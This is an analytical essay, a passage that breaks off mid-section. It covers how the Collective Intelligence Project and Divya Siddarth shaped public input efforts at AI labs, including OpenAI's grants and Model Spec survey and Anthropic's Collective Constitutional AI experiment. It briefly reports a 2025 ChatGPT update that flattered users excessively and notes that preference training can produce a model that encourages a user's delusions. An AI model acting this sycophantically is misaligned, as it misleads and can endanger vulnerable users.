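# Divya Siddarth's influence on public input programmes at AI labs

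## Who Siddarth is and what her organisation proposed

Divya Siddarth is a political economist and technologist who co-founded and directs the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), an American nonprofit that tries to give the public a say in how AI systems behave. Since 2023, several AI companies have run programmes with a similar aim. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, paid outside teams to try out democratic methods. Anthropic trained a version of its chatbot Claude on principles that a sample of Americans had written, and Meta convened large discussion forums. CIP worked directly on some of these programmes, while others only resemble its work, so Siddarth's influence has to be judged case by case.

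### Career and founding

Siddarth graduated from Stanford in 2018 and worked on other problems of collective choice before turning to AI. In a July 2023 OpenAI talk, *The Importance of Public Input in Designing AI Systems*, she said these included cybersecurity and activism, work in India, data cooperatives (groups that pool their members' data and govern its use together), Covid policy, and the bodies that set internet standards. She then worked on AI governance in the office of Microsoft's chief technology officer. She co-wrote *How AI Fails Us*, a Harvard policy brief urging funders to turn away from centralised general intelligence and towards cooperative systems, with Taiwan's digital democracy and Wikipedia as examples. She began a doctorate at the Oxford Internet Institute in October 2024.

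She told the podcast Computer Says Maybe that she started CIP in late 2022 with Saffron Huang, a friend who had been a research engineer at the AI lab DeepMind. People asked her why she would leave a good job at Microsoft for something so niche. Jasmine Wang also signed the launch announcement, in which the three promised to "prioritize pilots over papers".

Siddarth and Huang later worked for a time at the UK's AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests AI models, where Siddarth led work on AI and democracy. According to TIME, they set up a programme there to ask the public which risks the institute should test for. Huang left CIP in September 2024 to join the Anthropic team that had worked with them, while Siddarth stayed on as executive director.

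The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) is funded by grants. Its *A Roadmap to Democratic AI* (2024) lists five funders: the Ford and Amaranth foundations, the Omidyar Network, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and OneProject. CIP took no money from OpenAI or Anthropic for its 2023 projects with them and kept editorial control, according to Democracy Technologies' *Can Alignment Assemblies Bring Democracy to Silicon Valley*. That independence needs qualifying for later years, because the funders listed in CIP's review of 2025, *Democracy and AI*, include the philanthropic arm of Google, Google.org, and Google builds its own AI models.

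### The argument for new institutions

Siddarth's starting point is that a few companies decide when to release a model, how much risk to accept and what principles the model should follow, though these decisions affect a large part of humanity. In the 2023 talk, she argued that voting and buying, the usual ways people influence such decisions, have little effect here. Voters cannot see what happens inside the labs and have no clear way to object. Prices do little to determine which designs succeed, because the technology is opaque, moves fast and depends on unusual funding. In *We should all get to decide what to do about AI*, the post that launched its public input work, the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) added that regulation is slow and its tools are coarse. CIP proposed a set of new processes for "connecting the public to power".

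The last step is the weakest, because even if elections and markets handle AI badly, a new institution might not do better. Ordinary legislation also remains an alternative, and Democracy Technologies ended its report by wondering whether the job would fall to legislators after all, as it had with social media. CIP responded, in effect, by running experiments to test its proposal.

Its founding white paper put the problem more ambitiously. There the Collective Intelligence Project described a "transformative technology trilemma" among progress (more capable technology), participation (public input and self-determination) and safety (avoiding disproportionate risks). Each of the rival camps, in CIP's account, assumes that it must give one of these up:

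- "Capitalist acceleration" gives up safety. Venture-funded firms race ahead, and participation shrinks to what consumers buy and investors back.
- "Authoritarian technocracy" gives up participation. A small group controls dangerous technology in the name of safety, at the risk of illegitimacy and of the usual failures of central planning.
- "Shared stagnation" gives up progress. Communities gain power over technology mainly by slowing it down, and may forgo things like nuclear power or better public health.

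CIP thinks the trade-offs are less severe than the camps suppose and that better institutions could serve all three aims. The white paper illustrates this but offers little proof. It is more useful as a statement of CIP's two original goals. The first was "value elicitation", which meant finding out what people want and combining their conflicting answers. The second was to rebuild the organisations that develop technology, beginning with a "CI corporation" that would cap investors' returns. In August 2026, CIP listed six projects. Most were ways to gather public views or test models, and none was a corporation.

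Siddarth told the journalist Abha Malpani Naismith, in *Democratizing AI*, that early in her career she wanted people to have direct control over their data. Within a month she realised that nobody, herself included, wanted the chore, and that people wanted a trustworthy intermediary instead. She takes the same view of AI, saying that "what we need is a better intermediary layer" rather than direct democratic control of everything or government involvement in everything. She thinks the public should be involved when a decision depends on values, while engineers can keep the technical specifications.

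An intermediary of this kind depends on somebody choosing which citizens to ask and what to ask them. The essay *AI and Democratic Publics* makes a related criticism of the wider field, arguing that scholars of AI and democracy lean too heavily on deliberation and on choosing participants by lot, and neglect the enduring publics that shape collective behaviour. A thousand strangers who answer a survey and disperse are not a public in that sense, and they cannot come back a year later to object if they were ignored.

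### How an alignment assembly works

CIP's main method in 2023 was the "alignment assembly", a public input process tied to a specific decision about AI. Huang explained the design to Hannah Scott in the interview *Aligning Technology Development with Public Input*. The organisers begin with a decision they want to affect, such as which social harms a developer should measure, and ask whether public input would improve it. It often would, because a few researchers do not know how everyone else is using the technology.

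Next they choose the relevant public, which is hard. A representative sample includes people who have never thought about the subject, and a sample of users may contain only enthusiasts. The people whom the technology will hit hardest may be the right ones to ask, but they are difficult to identify when the technology is new. For its assembly on AI risks with OpenAI, CIP chose a representative sample of Americans.

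CIP favours wiki-surveys, in which participants vote on short statements and add their own for others to vote on. One such platform, Polis, also groups people by how they vote and identifies statements that every group supports. CIP uses it to look for what Siddarth calls "surprising agreement". Huang's reason for using these tools was that a citizens' assembly, where a small group studies a question together at length, costs too much and takes too long for the many smaller decisions a company makes. However, wiki-surveys give participants less opportunity to consider a question in depth. Democracy Technologies judged that CIP's early assemblies fell short of the usual standards for deliberation, citing their online-only format, their American focus and uncertainty over what they would change.

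The last element is a body that must respond. Huang described the aim as getting the decision-maker to commit to implementing what the public said. In practice, CIP accepted a weaker commitment from its partners. They served as a "committed audience", which in *Global Dialogues* means that they agreed to take the public's voice into account. A company can keep that promise by reading the results and responding to them, without changing anything.

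The Collective Intelligence Project's *Alignment Assemblies* lists five such processes for 2023, one with participants in the White House's Summit for Democracy and the others with OpenAI, Anthropic, Taiwan's digital ministry and the open-licensing organisation Creative Commons.

### The 2024 roadmap

In March 2024 CIP used the lessons of that year to set out six directions for the field:

1. Adjust models to the preferences of particular groups, which CIP calls collective fine-tuning. CIP conceded that it probably could not have done this without the developers of the training method, and wanted an open-source version that others could run.
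2. Bring the public in at more points in a model's life. Citizens might help set "red lines" for release, for example, or sit on "evaluation juries" after a serious incident.
3. Connect open-source programmers with people who work on democracy, since a model anyone can download may still leave them no say in how it develops.
4. Hold assemblies in five more regions, preferably including countries where many people label data for AI companies.
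5. Build AI tools for democracy itself, such as live translation and software that summarises large discussions.
6. Try new ways of governing AI developers, among them permanent stakeholder councils inside the labs, data cooperatives and publicly funded computing.

On the sixth point, CIP wrote that public input, its own speciality, is "necessary but not sufficient", and that a company's commitment to share its profits might do more for people's lives than asking their opinion.

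### Global Dialogues and model evaluations

CIP's 2023 assemblies were one-off events, and the two it ran with AI companies sampled only Americans. Global Dialogues, which it launched in full at the Paris AI summit in February 2025, consults people around the world every two months. CIP recruits participants through Prolific, a service that supplies people for online studies. They spend 15 to 60 minutes answering questions and reacting to one another's answers on the discussion platform Remesh. Outside organisations can submit questions. CIP counted six rounds in 2025, with more than 10,000 participants from over 70 countries.

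Zarinah Agnew, CIP's research director, reported that 56.6% of respondents trusted AI chatbots, while only 34.6% trusted the companies that make them. In the 2025 review, 13.7% said they knew someone who'd had a deeply concerning or reality-distorting experience with AI. Agnew reported that 37% thought AI could make better decisions than their government representatives, but the annual review puts the figure at 58% for local elected representatives. Different wording may explain some of that gap, but the gap is a reason not to rely on either number alone. CIP calls the project the world's most representative source on what people want from AI. However, one round drew about 1,000 people from 63 countries, an average of 16 per country, and an online panel misses anyone who is offline.

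CIP has also moved from asking people what they want to testing whether models provide it. CIP's *Notes on building collective intelligence into evals* argued that tests of raw ability and dangerous behaviour were advancing quickly, while tests of how models perform in a particular place or profession lagged. Its platform Weval lets people without technical training create tests of the latter kind. CIP's *Why You Should Care About AI Evaluations* explains that a doctor can describe cases from her clinic and what a good answer would contain, and Weval then runs those cases on the most popular models and scores the replies.

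Some of this work is substantial. For a test of political bias, about 1,000 American liberals, moderates and conservatives helped produce 400 prompts and 107 criteria, with over 70% agreement across the groups on what counts as bias. In India, CIP worked with Microsoft Research and Karya, an organisation that pays workers across the country for data tasks, to build Samiksha, a set of tests with more than 25,000 queries in 11 languages. Evaluations also have a practical advantage over assemblies because CIP can test a public model without its developer's cooperation, though the developer may not act on the results. CIP wrote that its evaluations had influenced model tuning, safety decisions and release planning in 2025, but it did not name any model that had changed.

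### What Siddarth has revised

By the end of 2024, the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) had lost some confidence in part of its original programme. In its review of the year, it wrote that it was a "fantasy" to think that aligning single models to human values could secure collective benefit, since the future would contain many interacting AI agents. This is in tension with a roadmap that had put fine-tuning models first only months earlier.

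Siddarth went further in a December 2025 talk, *AI + Democracy* (Siddarth, 2025). She said that democracy reconciles conflicting values, gathers information that no central authority has, and restrains concentrated power. In her view, public input helps with values and information but does little to restrain power, because the people consulted seldom have any leverage. She included CIP's own projects in that judgement: "All of these things we did voluntarily." This is a considerable concession from someone who has spent three years organising public input, and it matches the weakness of the committed audience.

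She proposes adding personal agents, AI systems that would choose, negotiate and walk away from bad deals on a person's behalf. These agents would empower people only if they represented their users faithfully and users could easily check on them. CIP has therefore begun testing how well models predict the views of different groups, comparing the predictions with answers from the Global Dialogues. In its plans for 2026, CIP calls for fiduciary rules that would oblige such agents to serve the people they represent. It also wants several governments and labs to routinely use its dialogues and evaluations by 2027.

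### How a developer sets a model's behaviour

Public input can change a model only through something its developer controls. A chatbot begins as a network trained to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. This gives it a lot of information but no consistent way of responding to people, which the developer adds through further training. In a common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare two answers to the same request and pick the better one. The developer then uses many of these choices to train the model to give the kind of answer people prefer. Siddarth said on Computer Says Maybe that people tend to pick the flattering answer, so this training can produce a model that encourages a user who hears voices in the walls.

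Developers also write rules in ordinary language for what the model should help with, what it should refuse and how it should handle disputed questions. Anthropic calls its document a constitution and trains its model partly by having it judge answers against that document. OpenAI calls its document the Model Spec. A developer can also steer a finished model with standing instructions placed before each conversation.

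The public could therefore compare answers, help write the rules, or help write the tests that a model must pass before release. An edit to a published rule is the easiest result for outsiders to see, but showing that the model behaves differently requires comparing its answers before and after the edit.

### Three kinds of evidence for influence

The best evidence that Siddarth's organisation, CIP, affected a lab's programme is joint work in which the record shows what CIP did. A citation or thanks in a lab's own document is weaker evidence, because it establishes contact but may leave CIP's effect unclear. Parallel development shows only that a lab did something similar, perhaps soon afterwards. CIP's statements that a company used its findings are only claims unless the company supports them.

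Parallel development proves little about influence because many people and organisations were working on these ideas. Taiwan was using Polis before CIP existed, and the White House called for public input into AI systems in October 2022, months before the first alignment assembly. The people involved also talked to each other regularly. *Deliberative Technology for Alignment* (Konya, Turan and colleagues, 2023) describes a forum that met roughly every two weeks for seven months from March 2023. Participants included Huang; Colin Megill, a co-founder of Polis; Teddy Lee and Tyna Eloundou of OpenAI; Iason Gabriel of DeepMind; and Alice Siu of the Stanford laboratory that worked on Meta's forums. If two of their organisations later ran similar programmes, either could have learned from the other, or both from someone else in the group.

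## OpenAI's grants, survey and changes to its rules for models

In May 2023, OpenAI announced a grant programme for experiments in democratic control of AI. In the announcement, *Democratic inputs to AI* (2023), the company called CIP a partner on public input, said it was contributing to the coming alignment assemblies, and thanked 23 people, including Siddarth and Huang. Andresen (2023), in *Shaping artificial intelligence through collective intelligence*, an article on OpenAI's forum, also described the partnership as a pilot of public input through the assemblies.

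This is good evidence of joint work on the assemblies, but weaker evidence that CIP shaped the grants, because OpenAI listed nine other inspirations for them, including Wikipedia, Polis and Twitter's Community Notes.

### The 2023 assembly on AI risks

The Collective Intelligence Project's *Participatory AI Risk Prioritization* (2023) describes a survey that the partnership produced. Over two weeks in June 2023, a sample of 1,000 Americans, representative by age, gender, income and region, said what they wanted to make sure of "when it comes to making AI safe for the public". They compared two statements at a time on the AllOurIdeas platform and chose the one they preferred. The platform then scored each statement by its wins and losses.

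The pool contained 136 statements, 92 from CIP and 44 from participants, and all five of the top statements came from participants. If the two sets had been equally popular, this would happen by chance about three times in a thousand. Statements added late collect fewer votes, so their scores are noisier and the true probability is somewhat higher. At the least, participants did more than rank CIP's ideas.

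The winning statement, with a score of 67, was that people should fully understand what these systems are, since relying too much on something they don't understand is "a huge concern". A call for sufficient regulation came second with 66. The lowest-ranked statement was that regulations should be dropped and AI allowed to "run wild".

CIP designed the exercise to find out which risks OpenAI should write tests for. But when it sorted the statements into 15 categories, the top three were oversight, understanding and governance, which all concern how to handle risks in general, so CIP widened its recommendations. Misuse was the highest-ranked specific risk.

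Under its moderation rules, CIP removed statements it could not act on, such as a participant's view that humankind should not be dabbling in AI at all. The ranking shows strong support for regulation, but because of these removals it cannot show how many people would have preferred to stop AI development.

Six participants then met OpenAI staff at a roundtable. CIP picked them from the first volunteers to reply, so they were unusually keen. One of them, a daily ChatGPT user, compared it to GPS, which had stopped people from memorising routes, and said she saw herself "falling into that same trap".

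CIP made six recommendations, and OpenAI wrote a response for the same report:

| CIP's recommendation | OpenAI's response |
| --- | --- |
| Monitor effects after release | Said it was dedicated to understanding these effects and sharing insights, but gave no plan |
| Create tests for overreliance | Agreed on the need for more thorough evaluation, but named no test |
| Show that usage policies are being enforced | No direct answer |
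| Share data on how people use the models | Offered insights on effects in general, but did not promise usage data |
| Explain the technology in accessible language | Pointed to existing blog posts |
| Create and empower forums for public input | Pointed to its grants and its network of outside testers |

OpenAI attended the roundtable and considered and responded to the findings, as it had agreed to. It also sent the poll to some ChatGPT users. It made a general commitment to research and partnerships in line with the recommendations, but the commitment included no deadline and no change to any model.

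### The ten grants

The grant programme was much larger than the assembly. OpenAI's nonprofit arm offered ten $100,000 grants for prototypes of a democratic process for deciding how AI systems should behave. Each team had to involve at least 500 participants, publish its findings by October 2023 and release its code. The suggested questions included when a chatbot should give medical advice and how it should describe the views of public figures.

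OpenAI wrote that the experiments were "not (at least for now) intended to be binding for decisions" and that the teams' answers mattered less than improvements in the process. It described the work as a complement to government regulation, not a substitute for it.

Nearly 1,000 applications arrived from 113 countries, according to OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024). A committee of staff and outside experts chose the ten winners, and CIP was not one of them. The winning projects took quite different approaches:

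- The Collective Dialogues team had participants deliberate and then looked for policies that people across political divides would support. Its process combined AI-generated policy clauses with expert editing and a final vote.
- Inclusive.AI gave people voting tokens to spread across many statements, so that they could show how strongly they felt as well as which side they took.
- Generative Social Choice used mathematical theory to choose a few positions that would represent the range of opinion, instead of producing a single compromise.

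Many of the teams also found that people's opinions changed often, even from day to day, so a single survey may capture a passing mood. OpenAI concluded that a good process should reach people's more stable values and repeat often enough to detect real changes.

Recruitment skewed some results. Several teams found that people recruited online were more optimistic about AI, which went along with greater support for how AI models behave. Most teams had serious difficulty reaching people with poor internet access. Including more countries did not fully solve the problem. The team from Rappler, a Philippine news organisation, found that speech recognition tools worked poorly in Tagalog, Binisaya and Hiligaynon, which made it hard to transcribe what participants said.

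The results on polarised groups were more encouraging. Every guideline that the Collective Dialogues team produced with American participants had over 72% support among Democrats, independents and Republicans alike, even on vaccine information. But in each session, a few people thought it was wrong to stop an AI from answering certain questions, whatever the reason, and majority voting overrode them. High agreement across parties can hide such a minority, since its members may be spread across parties.

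### The Collective Alignment team

OpenAI announced in the same January 2024 post that it was forming a "Collective Alignment" team. The team would build a system for collecting public input on model behaviour and encoding it into OpenAI's models, and run pilots with the grant teams' prototypes. At a forum event that April, OpenAI confirmed that the team had grown out of the grants. The event page, OpenAI's *Collective Alignment*, lists Teddy Lee as a product manager on the team.

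OpenAI's work on collective alignment continued with the same purpose and some of the same people, but it is unclear whether a separate team still exists. In *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (February 2025), the company reported that pilot studies with around 1,000 people had informed some of its changes to the Model Spec. By August 2025 it was calling collective alignment "a research effort", and its list of core contributors included Tyna Eloundou, who had written the 2024 announcement with Lee. Eloundou and two of the other 2025 contributors published a follow-up in January 2026.

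Neither the January 2024 post nor the August 2025 post credits CIP. This is weak evidence against CIP's influence, because the first post was about ten grantees and CIP wasn't one of them. Lee and Eloundou also knew Huang from the 2023 discussion forum, so they may have exchanged ideas without crediting each other.

The method of OpenAI's 2025 survey is better evidence about CIP's influence than the lack of a credit to CIP. In CIP's wiki-surveys, people write statements and vote on one another's. In OpenAI's survey, participants ranked answers that OpenAI had prepared, and other participants did not see the criteria they wrote. The method owes little to CIP's, so if CIP influenced the survey, it was probably through the general case for consulting the public.

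### How the 2025 survey worked

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) sets out the procedure. The company recruited about 1,000 people living in 19 countries, a third of them in the United States. All had to read English, though they could explain their choices in their own language. OpenAI did not ask them to read the Model Spec, which is long. It worked from examples instead:

1. Researchers selected prompts on which reasonable people might disagree about the best reply. For each they generated three answers reflecting different opinions and added a fourth from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model.
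2. Each participant took between 5 and 20 prompts, ranked the four answers to each and explained the ranking. Participants also rated criteria for a good answer and could write their own.
3. A reasoning model, the "Model Spec Ranker", ranked the same four answers by how well they followed the Spec.
4. Where the people and the ranker disagreed most, OpenAI looked for a change to the Spec that would narrow the gap. In one version of this step, a model drafted changes and tested whether they improved agreement. In the other, a researcher read the responses and drafted the changes.
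5. The proposals went to internal review, where OpenAI adopted, deferred or rejected them.

When drafting changes, the researcher noticed, for instance, that participants would want a model to pick up on indirect signs of suicidal intent. The automated method missed this, but it could handle far more responses.

On average, people agreed with the ranker about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity. They disagreed mainly over political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

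The 80% figure is most likely the share of answer pairs that the ranker and the participant put in the same order, a measure that *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) later used on the same data. For example, one prompt in the dataset asks whether a universal basic income would help the US economy. Suppose a participant ranks the four answers A, B, C, D, and the ranker puts them in the order A, C, B, D. Four answers make six pairs (AB, AC, AD, BC, BD and CD). The two rankings differ only on the order of B and C, so they agree on five of the six pairs, or 83%.

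On this measure, an average of 80% means that people and the ranker disagreed on the order of a little more than one pair per prompt. Random guessing would score 50%. If OpenAI instead counted how often the first choices matched, guessing would score 25%, and 80% would be more impressive.

Either way, the 80% figure does not measure public approval of the Model Spec. OpenAI warned that the ranker had already been trained on data about human preferences, which probably affected how it interpreted the rules. Its rankings may therefore match people's partly because of that training. Having the same model rank the answers without the Spec would show how much of the agreement comes from the Spec. The sample may also have raised the figure, if these participants were as favourable to AI as the online recruits in the grant projects.

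### What changed in the Model Spec

One of the adopted changes concerned political content. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a consultancy's summary of the survey, reproduces the old and new wording. The old text allowed "general persuasive political content" that did not exploit the characteristics of a person or group. The new text allows content for "an unspecified or broad audience" under the same condition, and adds that this applies regardless of the topic, politician or party.

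This wording appears in the October 27 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), so the company did make the change. In an example in that version, a user asks for a speech on why one candidate is the best choice, and the model should write it. The older rule already permitted general persuasion, so the amendment made the permission clearer but added little to it.

OpenAI did not adopt two other proposals, which would have changed what the model may do. Many participants wanted more political content tailored to particular people, but OpenAI refused because of the risk of large-scale individualised political targeting. A large share also supported erotica for consenting adults. OpenAI agreed with the aim but said it needed more research and product work to offer this safely. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) gives the same account of all three decisions.

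Both restrictions remained in the October version. The rule against targeted political persuasion is at the "root" level, which neither users nor outside developers can override. The restriction on erotica is one level down, with a note that OpenAI was exploring ways to allow it in age-appropriate settings. According to the note, this interest came from feedback on the first Model Spec in May 2024, more than a year before the survey results.

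Changing the Spec also does not immediately change how a model behaves. *SpecEval* (2025), an audit of 16 models from six developers, gave GPT-4.1 an average score of 79% for following OpenAI's rules, with lower scores on avoiding political manipulation. That model is now old, and OpenAI reported broad improvement in newer ones in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026). The company also acknowledged that training can lag behind the Spec, which usually describes behaviour up to three months ahead.

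OpenAI returned to the survey in January 2026, mainly to make better use of the data. Hitzig and colleagues turned the participants' criteria into scoring guides for 986 prompts. To check the guides, they asked 982 people, 685 of them from the original survey, to rank new answers to 140 of the prompts. The guides matched the group's combined ranking on about three-quarters of pairs of answers, but matched individuals' choices only a little over 60% of the time.

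The researchers recommended using the guides mainly to diagnose models and did not propose new rules. In March, OpenAI still listed collective alignment among the public feedback mechanisms it was investing in. Neither post announced a second survey to revise the Model Spec.

### Participation without power

A natural objection is that these efforts let people speak while the company keeps every decision. Siddarth has made a similar point, counting CIP's own voluntary projects among those that do little to restrain power. In 2023 OpenAI itself asked grant applicants to guard against "participation washing", or using consultation to make a decision look more democratic than it is.

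The 2025 survey is open to this charge. OpenAI chose the prompts, generated the answers, built the ranker that interpreted the rules, drafted the amendments and approved them without taking the final proposals back to the participants. It also wrote that public input was less likely to change rules higher in the Spec's hierarchy, so people had the least influence over the firmest restrictions. OpenAI explained in 2026 that any employee can propose a change to the Spec and that a group drawn from across the company gives final approval.

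The 2025 survey also fell short of OpenAI's own standard. In 2023, OpenAI defined a democratic process as one in which a broadly representative group exchanges opinions, deliberates and ultimately decides on an outcome by transparent means. The people surveyed ranked answers on their own and did not decide on an outcome.

OpenAI had serious reasons for not treating the results as binding. A thousand people who read English cannot represent everyone who uses ChatGPT. Participants compared replies to particular prompts without weighing the wider effects of a general rule. Millions of political messages, each written for one voter, could distort an election even though any one of them may look harmless. Participants who supported erotica had not been asked to weigh it against children's safety or emotional dependence. OpenAI concluded that larger changes would need more deliberation and expert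 advice.

I find this persuasive as a case against adopting the two proposals straight away, but less so as a defence of the process.

The participants overlooked these trade-offs largely because the survey didn't present them. Some of OpenAI's grantees had built processes in which people discuss a policy before voting on it, and OpenAI could have used one of these for the two contested proposals.

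The public gained some means of holding OpenAI to account. In 2023 the company had answered CIP's recommendations only in general terms. This time it released the survey data and gave reasons for its two main refusals, so outsiders can check its reading of the responses and dispute its reasons. But nothing obliges OpenAI to run another survey, or to reconsider if critics show that it misread this one.

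### Reporting problems after release

Even a binding survey would cover only the situations its organisers thought to ask about. Participants in the 2023 assembly seem to have recognised this, as they ranked a plan for understanding the harms of AI tools "after they are put out into the world" 22nd of the 136 statements, and assessment both before and after release 33rd. The Collective Intelligence Project made monitoring after release its first recommendation and noted that most companies had published no plan for it.

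The same point supports letting users report problems. A person whose chatbot has encouraged a delusion or given dangerous medical advice knows something that no ranking exercise would reveal. OpenAI acknowledges that some cases "only show up at scale", and it uses feedback forms and public criticism to revise the Model Spec. In 2025 an update made ChatGPT flatter its users excessively, which became obvious once people were using it. According to *SpecEval*, the episode led OpenAI to reveal more about how it evaluates its models.

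Even with a feedback form, only the company can see how many people reported the same fault and what it did in response. CIP asked companies to disclose some of this information by sharing evidence of harm with the relevant outsiders and publishing totals for misuse and the action they took, as YouTube does for videos it removes.

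## Anthropic's model trained on principles from the public

In 2023, Siddarth and Huang worked with Anthropic on a method called Collective Constitutional AI. About 1,000 Americans proposed rules for a chatbot and voted on them, and Anthropic trained a model on the rules with the broadest support. This gave the public a more direct role than OpenAI's 2025 survey, after which staff decided which public views to write into the Model Spec.

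*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) is unusually clear about who did what. Siddarth and Huang collected the public's statements. With Liane Lovitt and Deep Ganguli of Anthropic, they turned the statements into principles, and Thomas Liao, also at Anthropic, trained the models.

Anthropic had already developed the underlying technique, Constitutional AI. A model produces two answers to a prompt, and a grader model picks the one that better fits a written principle, such as "Choose the response that is least threatening or aggressive". Anthropic trains a preference model on many such choices, and that model then scores answers during reinforcement learning. Changing the principles therefore changes what the training rewards. The Collective Intelligence Project's *CIP and Anthropic launch Collective Constitutional AI* explains that the technique appealed to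 CIP because the public can understand rules in ordinary language and help write them.

### Who took part and what they could propose

The survey company PureSpectrum recruited 1,002 US adults to match the population by age, gender, income and region. The researchers could not balance the sample by race with its tools. They admitted only people who had discussed generative AI with friends or family in the past month and had read news about it in the past four months. In pilots without this screen, people had submitted confused or off-topic statements.

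Huang and colleagues assumed the screen would cause little bias, because 58% of Americans had heard of or used ChatGPT by March 2023. This defence is weak because many people who have heard of ChatGPT don't read about it and discuss it. The sample probably contained too many people interested in AI, and demographic quotas cannot correct for that.

Participants used a modified version of Polis. They voted "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on statements and normally had to cast 30 votes before adding their own, which reduced duplicates. In all, they submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. (The researchers give an average of 34 votes per person, though these totals work out at 38. The vote count may include people whom they later removed as invalid.)

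The researchers started the process with 21 "seed statements" of their own to show what a suitable statement looked like, seven of them inspired by Anthropic's existing constitution. They thought the seed statements were unlikely to have affected the outcome much, since mainly the earliest voters would have seen them.

According to the published lists, at least nine of the 21 seed statements survive in the final public constitution, alone or merged with participants' statements. Five of those nine came from Anthropic's text, including one about respecting "human rights to freedom, universal equality, fair treatment" and protection against discrimination. *Collective Constitutional AI*, Anthropic's 2023 blog post announcing the results, gives this principle as an example of overlap between the public's constitution and the company's own. Participants voted for it, so their agreement may be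 real, but they did not come up with it independently.

CIP alone moderated the statements, using criteria it had agreed with Anthropic, and 275 remained. It removed duplicates, nonsense, hateful statements and demands that a written principle could not meet, such as having the AI report illegal activity. Where possible, it reworded statements instead of deleting them. Some of the statements it removed were real opinions about policy. For example, one participant wanted to keep people with criminal records from using AI, but the organisers were asking only how a chatbot should behave.

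### Scoring statements by consensus

Polis places participants on a two-dimensional map according to how they voted and then sorts them into clusters. Here it found two opinion groups, A and B. The researchers scored each statement by its group-aware consensus (GAC), which multiplies the rates of agreement in the groups:

GAC(s) = P(agree | A, s) × P(agree | B, s)

In this formula, s is the statement and each P is the estimated probability that a random member of that group agrees with it. The score runs from 0 to 1.

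Suppose group A has 800 members, 95% of whom agree with a statement, and group B has 200 members, 40% of whom agree. Overall, 760 + 80 = 840 of the 1,000 people agree, or 84%. The statement would easily win an ordinary vote, but its score is only 0.95 × 0.40 = 0.38, far below the experiment's median of 0.70.

The researchers based their cut-off on the number of ideas in Anthropic's constitution, not on a chosen level of agreement. They counted 95 distinct ideas in it and took the highest-scoring public statements until they had 95 ideas as well. They wanted the two constitutions to have a similar length and density because they weren't sure the training would work otherwise. The resulting cut-off was about 0.723, which a statement could reach with roughly 85% agreement in both groups.

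### From statements to training principles

Three researchers independently merged similar statements and settled their differences by consensus. For example, they combined "AI should be easily understandable" with a request for clear and concise answers. Merging kept an idea from gaining extra weight just because several people had submitted it separately. Anthropic later wrote that it was unsure about this choice, since keeping the duplicates might have represented majority opinion better.

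The researchers then reworded the statements as instructions to the grader. "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". The resulting 75 principles had equal weight, and there was no rule for resolving conflicts between them. Under one principle, the grader chooses the answer most likely to go along with the conversation "without filter", and under another, the "least scary" answer. Huang and colleagues left the model to handle such trade-offs and acknowledged that these trade-offs need much more human input.

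*Beyond Preferences* (2026) describes a newer method, Grounded Constitutional AI, that would automate much of the merging. It uses machine learning to condense many people's preferences, reasons and stated values into a short constitution. This could make the process cheaper to repeat, but someone would still have to decide how the software groups ideas and which it keeps.

### How the two constitutions differed

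Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023) lists the 75 public principles beside the company's 58. The researchers judged that roughly half of the concepts overlapped. The public principles emphasised objectivity, balanced information and accessibility more, including accessibility for people with disabilities. More than half of them encouraged good behaviour, while the company's principles focused more on avoiding bad behaviour.

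Anthropic's constitution had four principles about avoiding offence to people from non-Western or less industrialised cultures, and three about not posing as a doctor, lawyer or financial adviser. Its last 15 principles mostly concerned threats to humanity and an AI's desire for power, self-preservation or an identity of its own. The public version covered those dangers more briefly, though it included a principle against "jealousy towards humans".

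A principle may be missing from the public constitution only because nobody thought of it, but the absence of a seed statement is more informative because the researchers put the seeds to a vote. The constitution leaves out seeds about respecting non-Western perspectives, not giving official professional advice and not claiming a human-like identity, as well as "The AI should act in support of democracy". Presumably these did not win enough agreement across the two groups.

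### What the tests found

Anthropic trained two models the size of Claude Instant, its smaller commercial model at the time. Both used the same training data, settings and random seeds, and they differed only in their constitutions. The researchers also tested Claude Instant 1.2 for reference, though its product features made that comparison less controlled.

| Model | MMLU (knowledge and language), % correct | GSM8K (school mathematics), % correct | Helpfulness, Elo score | Harm, Elo score (labels conflict) |
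| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Public model | 72.3 | 85.6 | 6.0 ± 9.1 | 0.0 ± 8.9 |
| Company model | 72.4 | 85.2 | 8.0 ± 9.2 | 22.0 ± 8.9 |
| Claude Instant 1.2 | 73.2 | 86.4 | 0 | 0 |

The new principles did not reduce the model's general ability. The public and company models differed mainly on BBQ, a test of whether a model relies on stereotypes when a question lacks the information needed to answer it. The public model showed less bias on all nine social dimensions, especially disability and physical appearance.

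Anthropic called this difference "clear but small". The researchers compared only one model per constitution, so they could not tell how much the scores would vary between training runs. The public model declined to give opinions more often in another test, so some of its improvement on BBQ may come from a general tendency to answer that it cannot tell.

The Elo scores come from people who chatted with two models at once and chose the better response, with 500 comparisons for each pair of models. The helpfulness scores did not differ significantly. Huang and colleagues describe the other result inconsistently. They label it "Harmfulness" in their table and call it "harmlessness" in their text, then conclude that people found the company model slightly more *helpful*. Since the scores are based on how often raters preferred a model, raters most likely judged the company model slightly less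 harmful. Huang and colleagues call the difference only just significant, whereas Anthropic's earlier blog post reported no significant difference. On the usual Elo scale, a 22-point lead means winning about 53% of comparisons, so the effect is small however the result is interpreted.

OpinionQA compares a model's answers to survey questions with those of different political groups. Both models' answers were closer to those of liberals than to those of conservatives, and public input did not measurably change that balance. Asking a representative sample for principles therefore did not produce a model with representative opinions. The public model's answers were also two to three percentage points less similar to every group's, probably because it refused to answer more often.

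Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they had no direct measure of whether the model followed its constitution, so they wrote prompts designed to bring out differences between the models. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public model explained the evidence that it was real, while the company model declined to take a view. That fits the public's emphasis on facts, but examples that the researchers picked cannot show how often the model behaved this way.

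Some of their examples also count against the public model:

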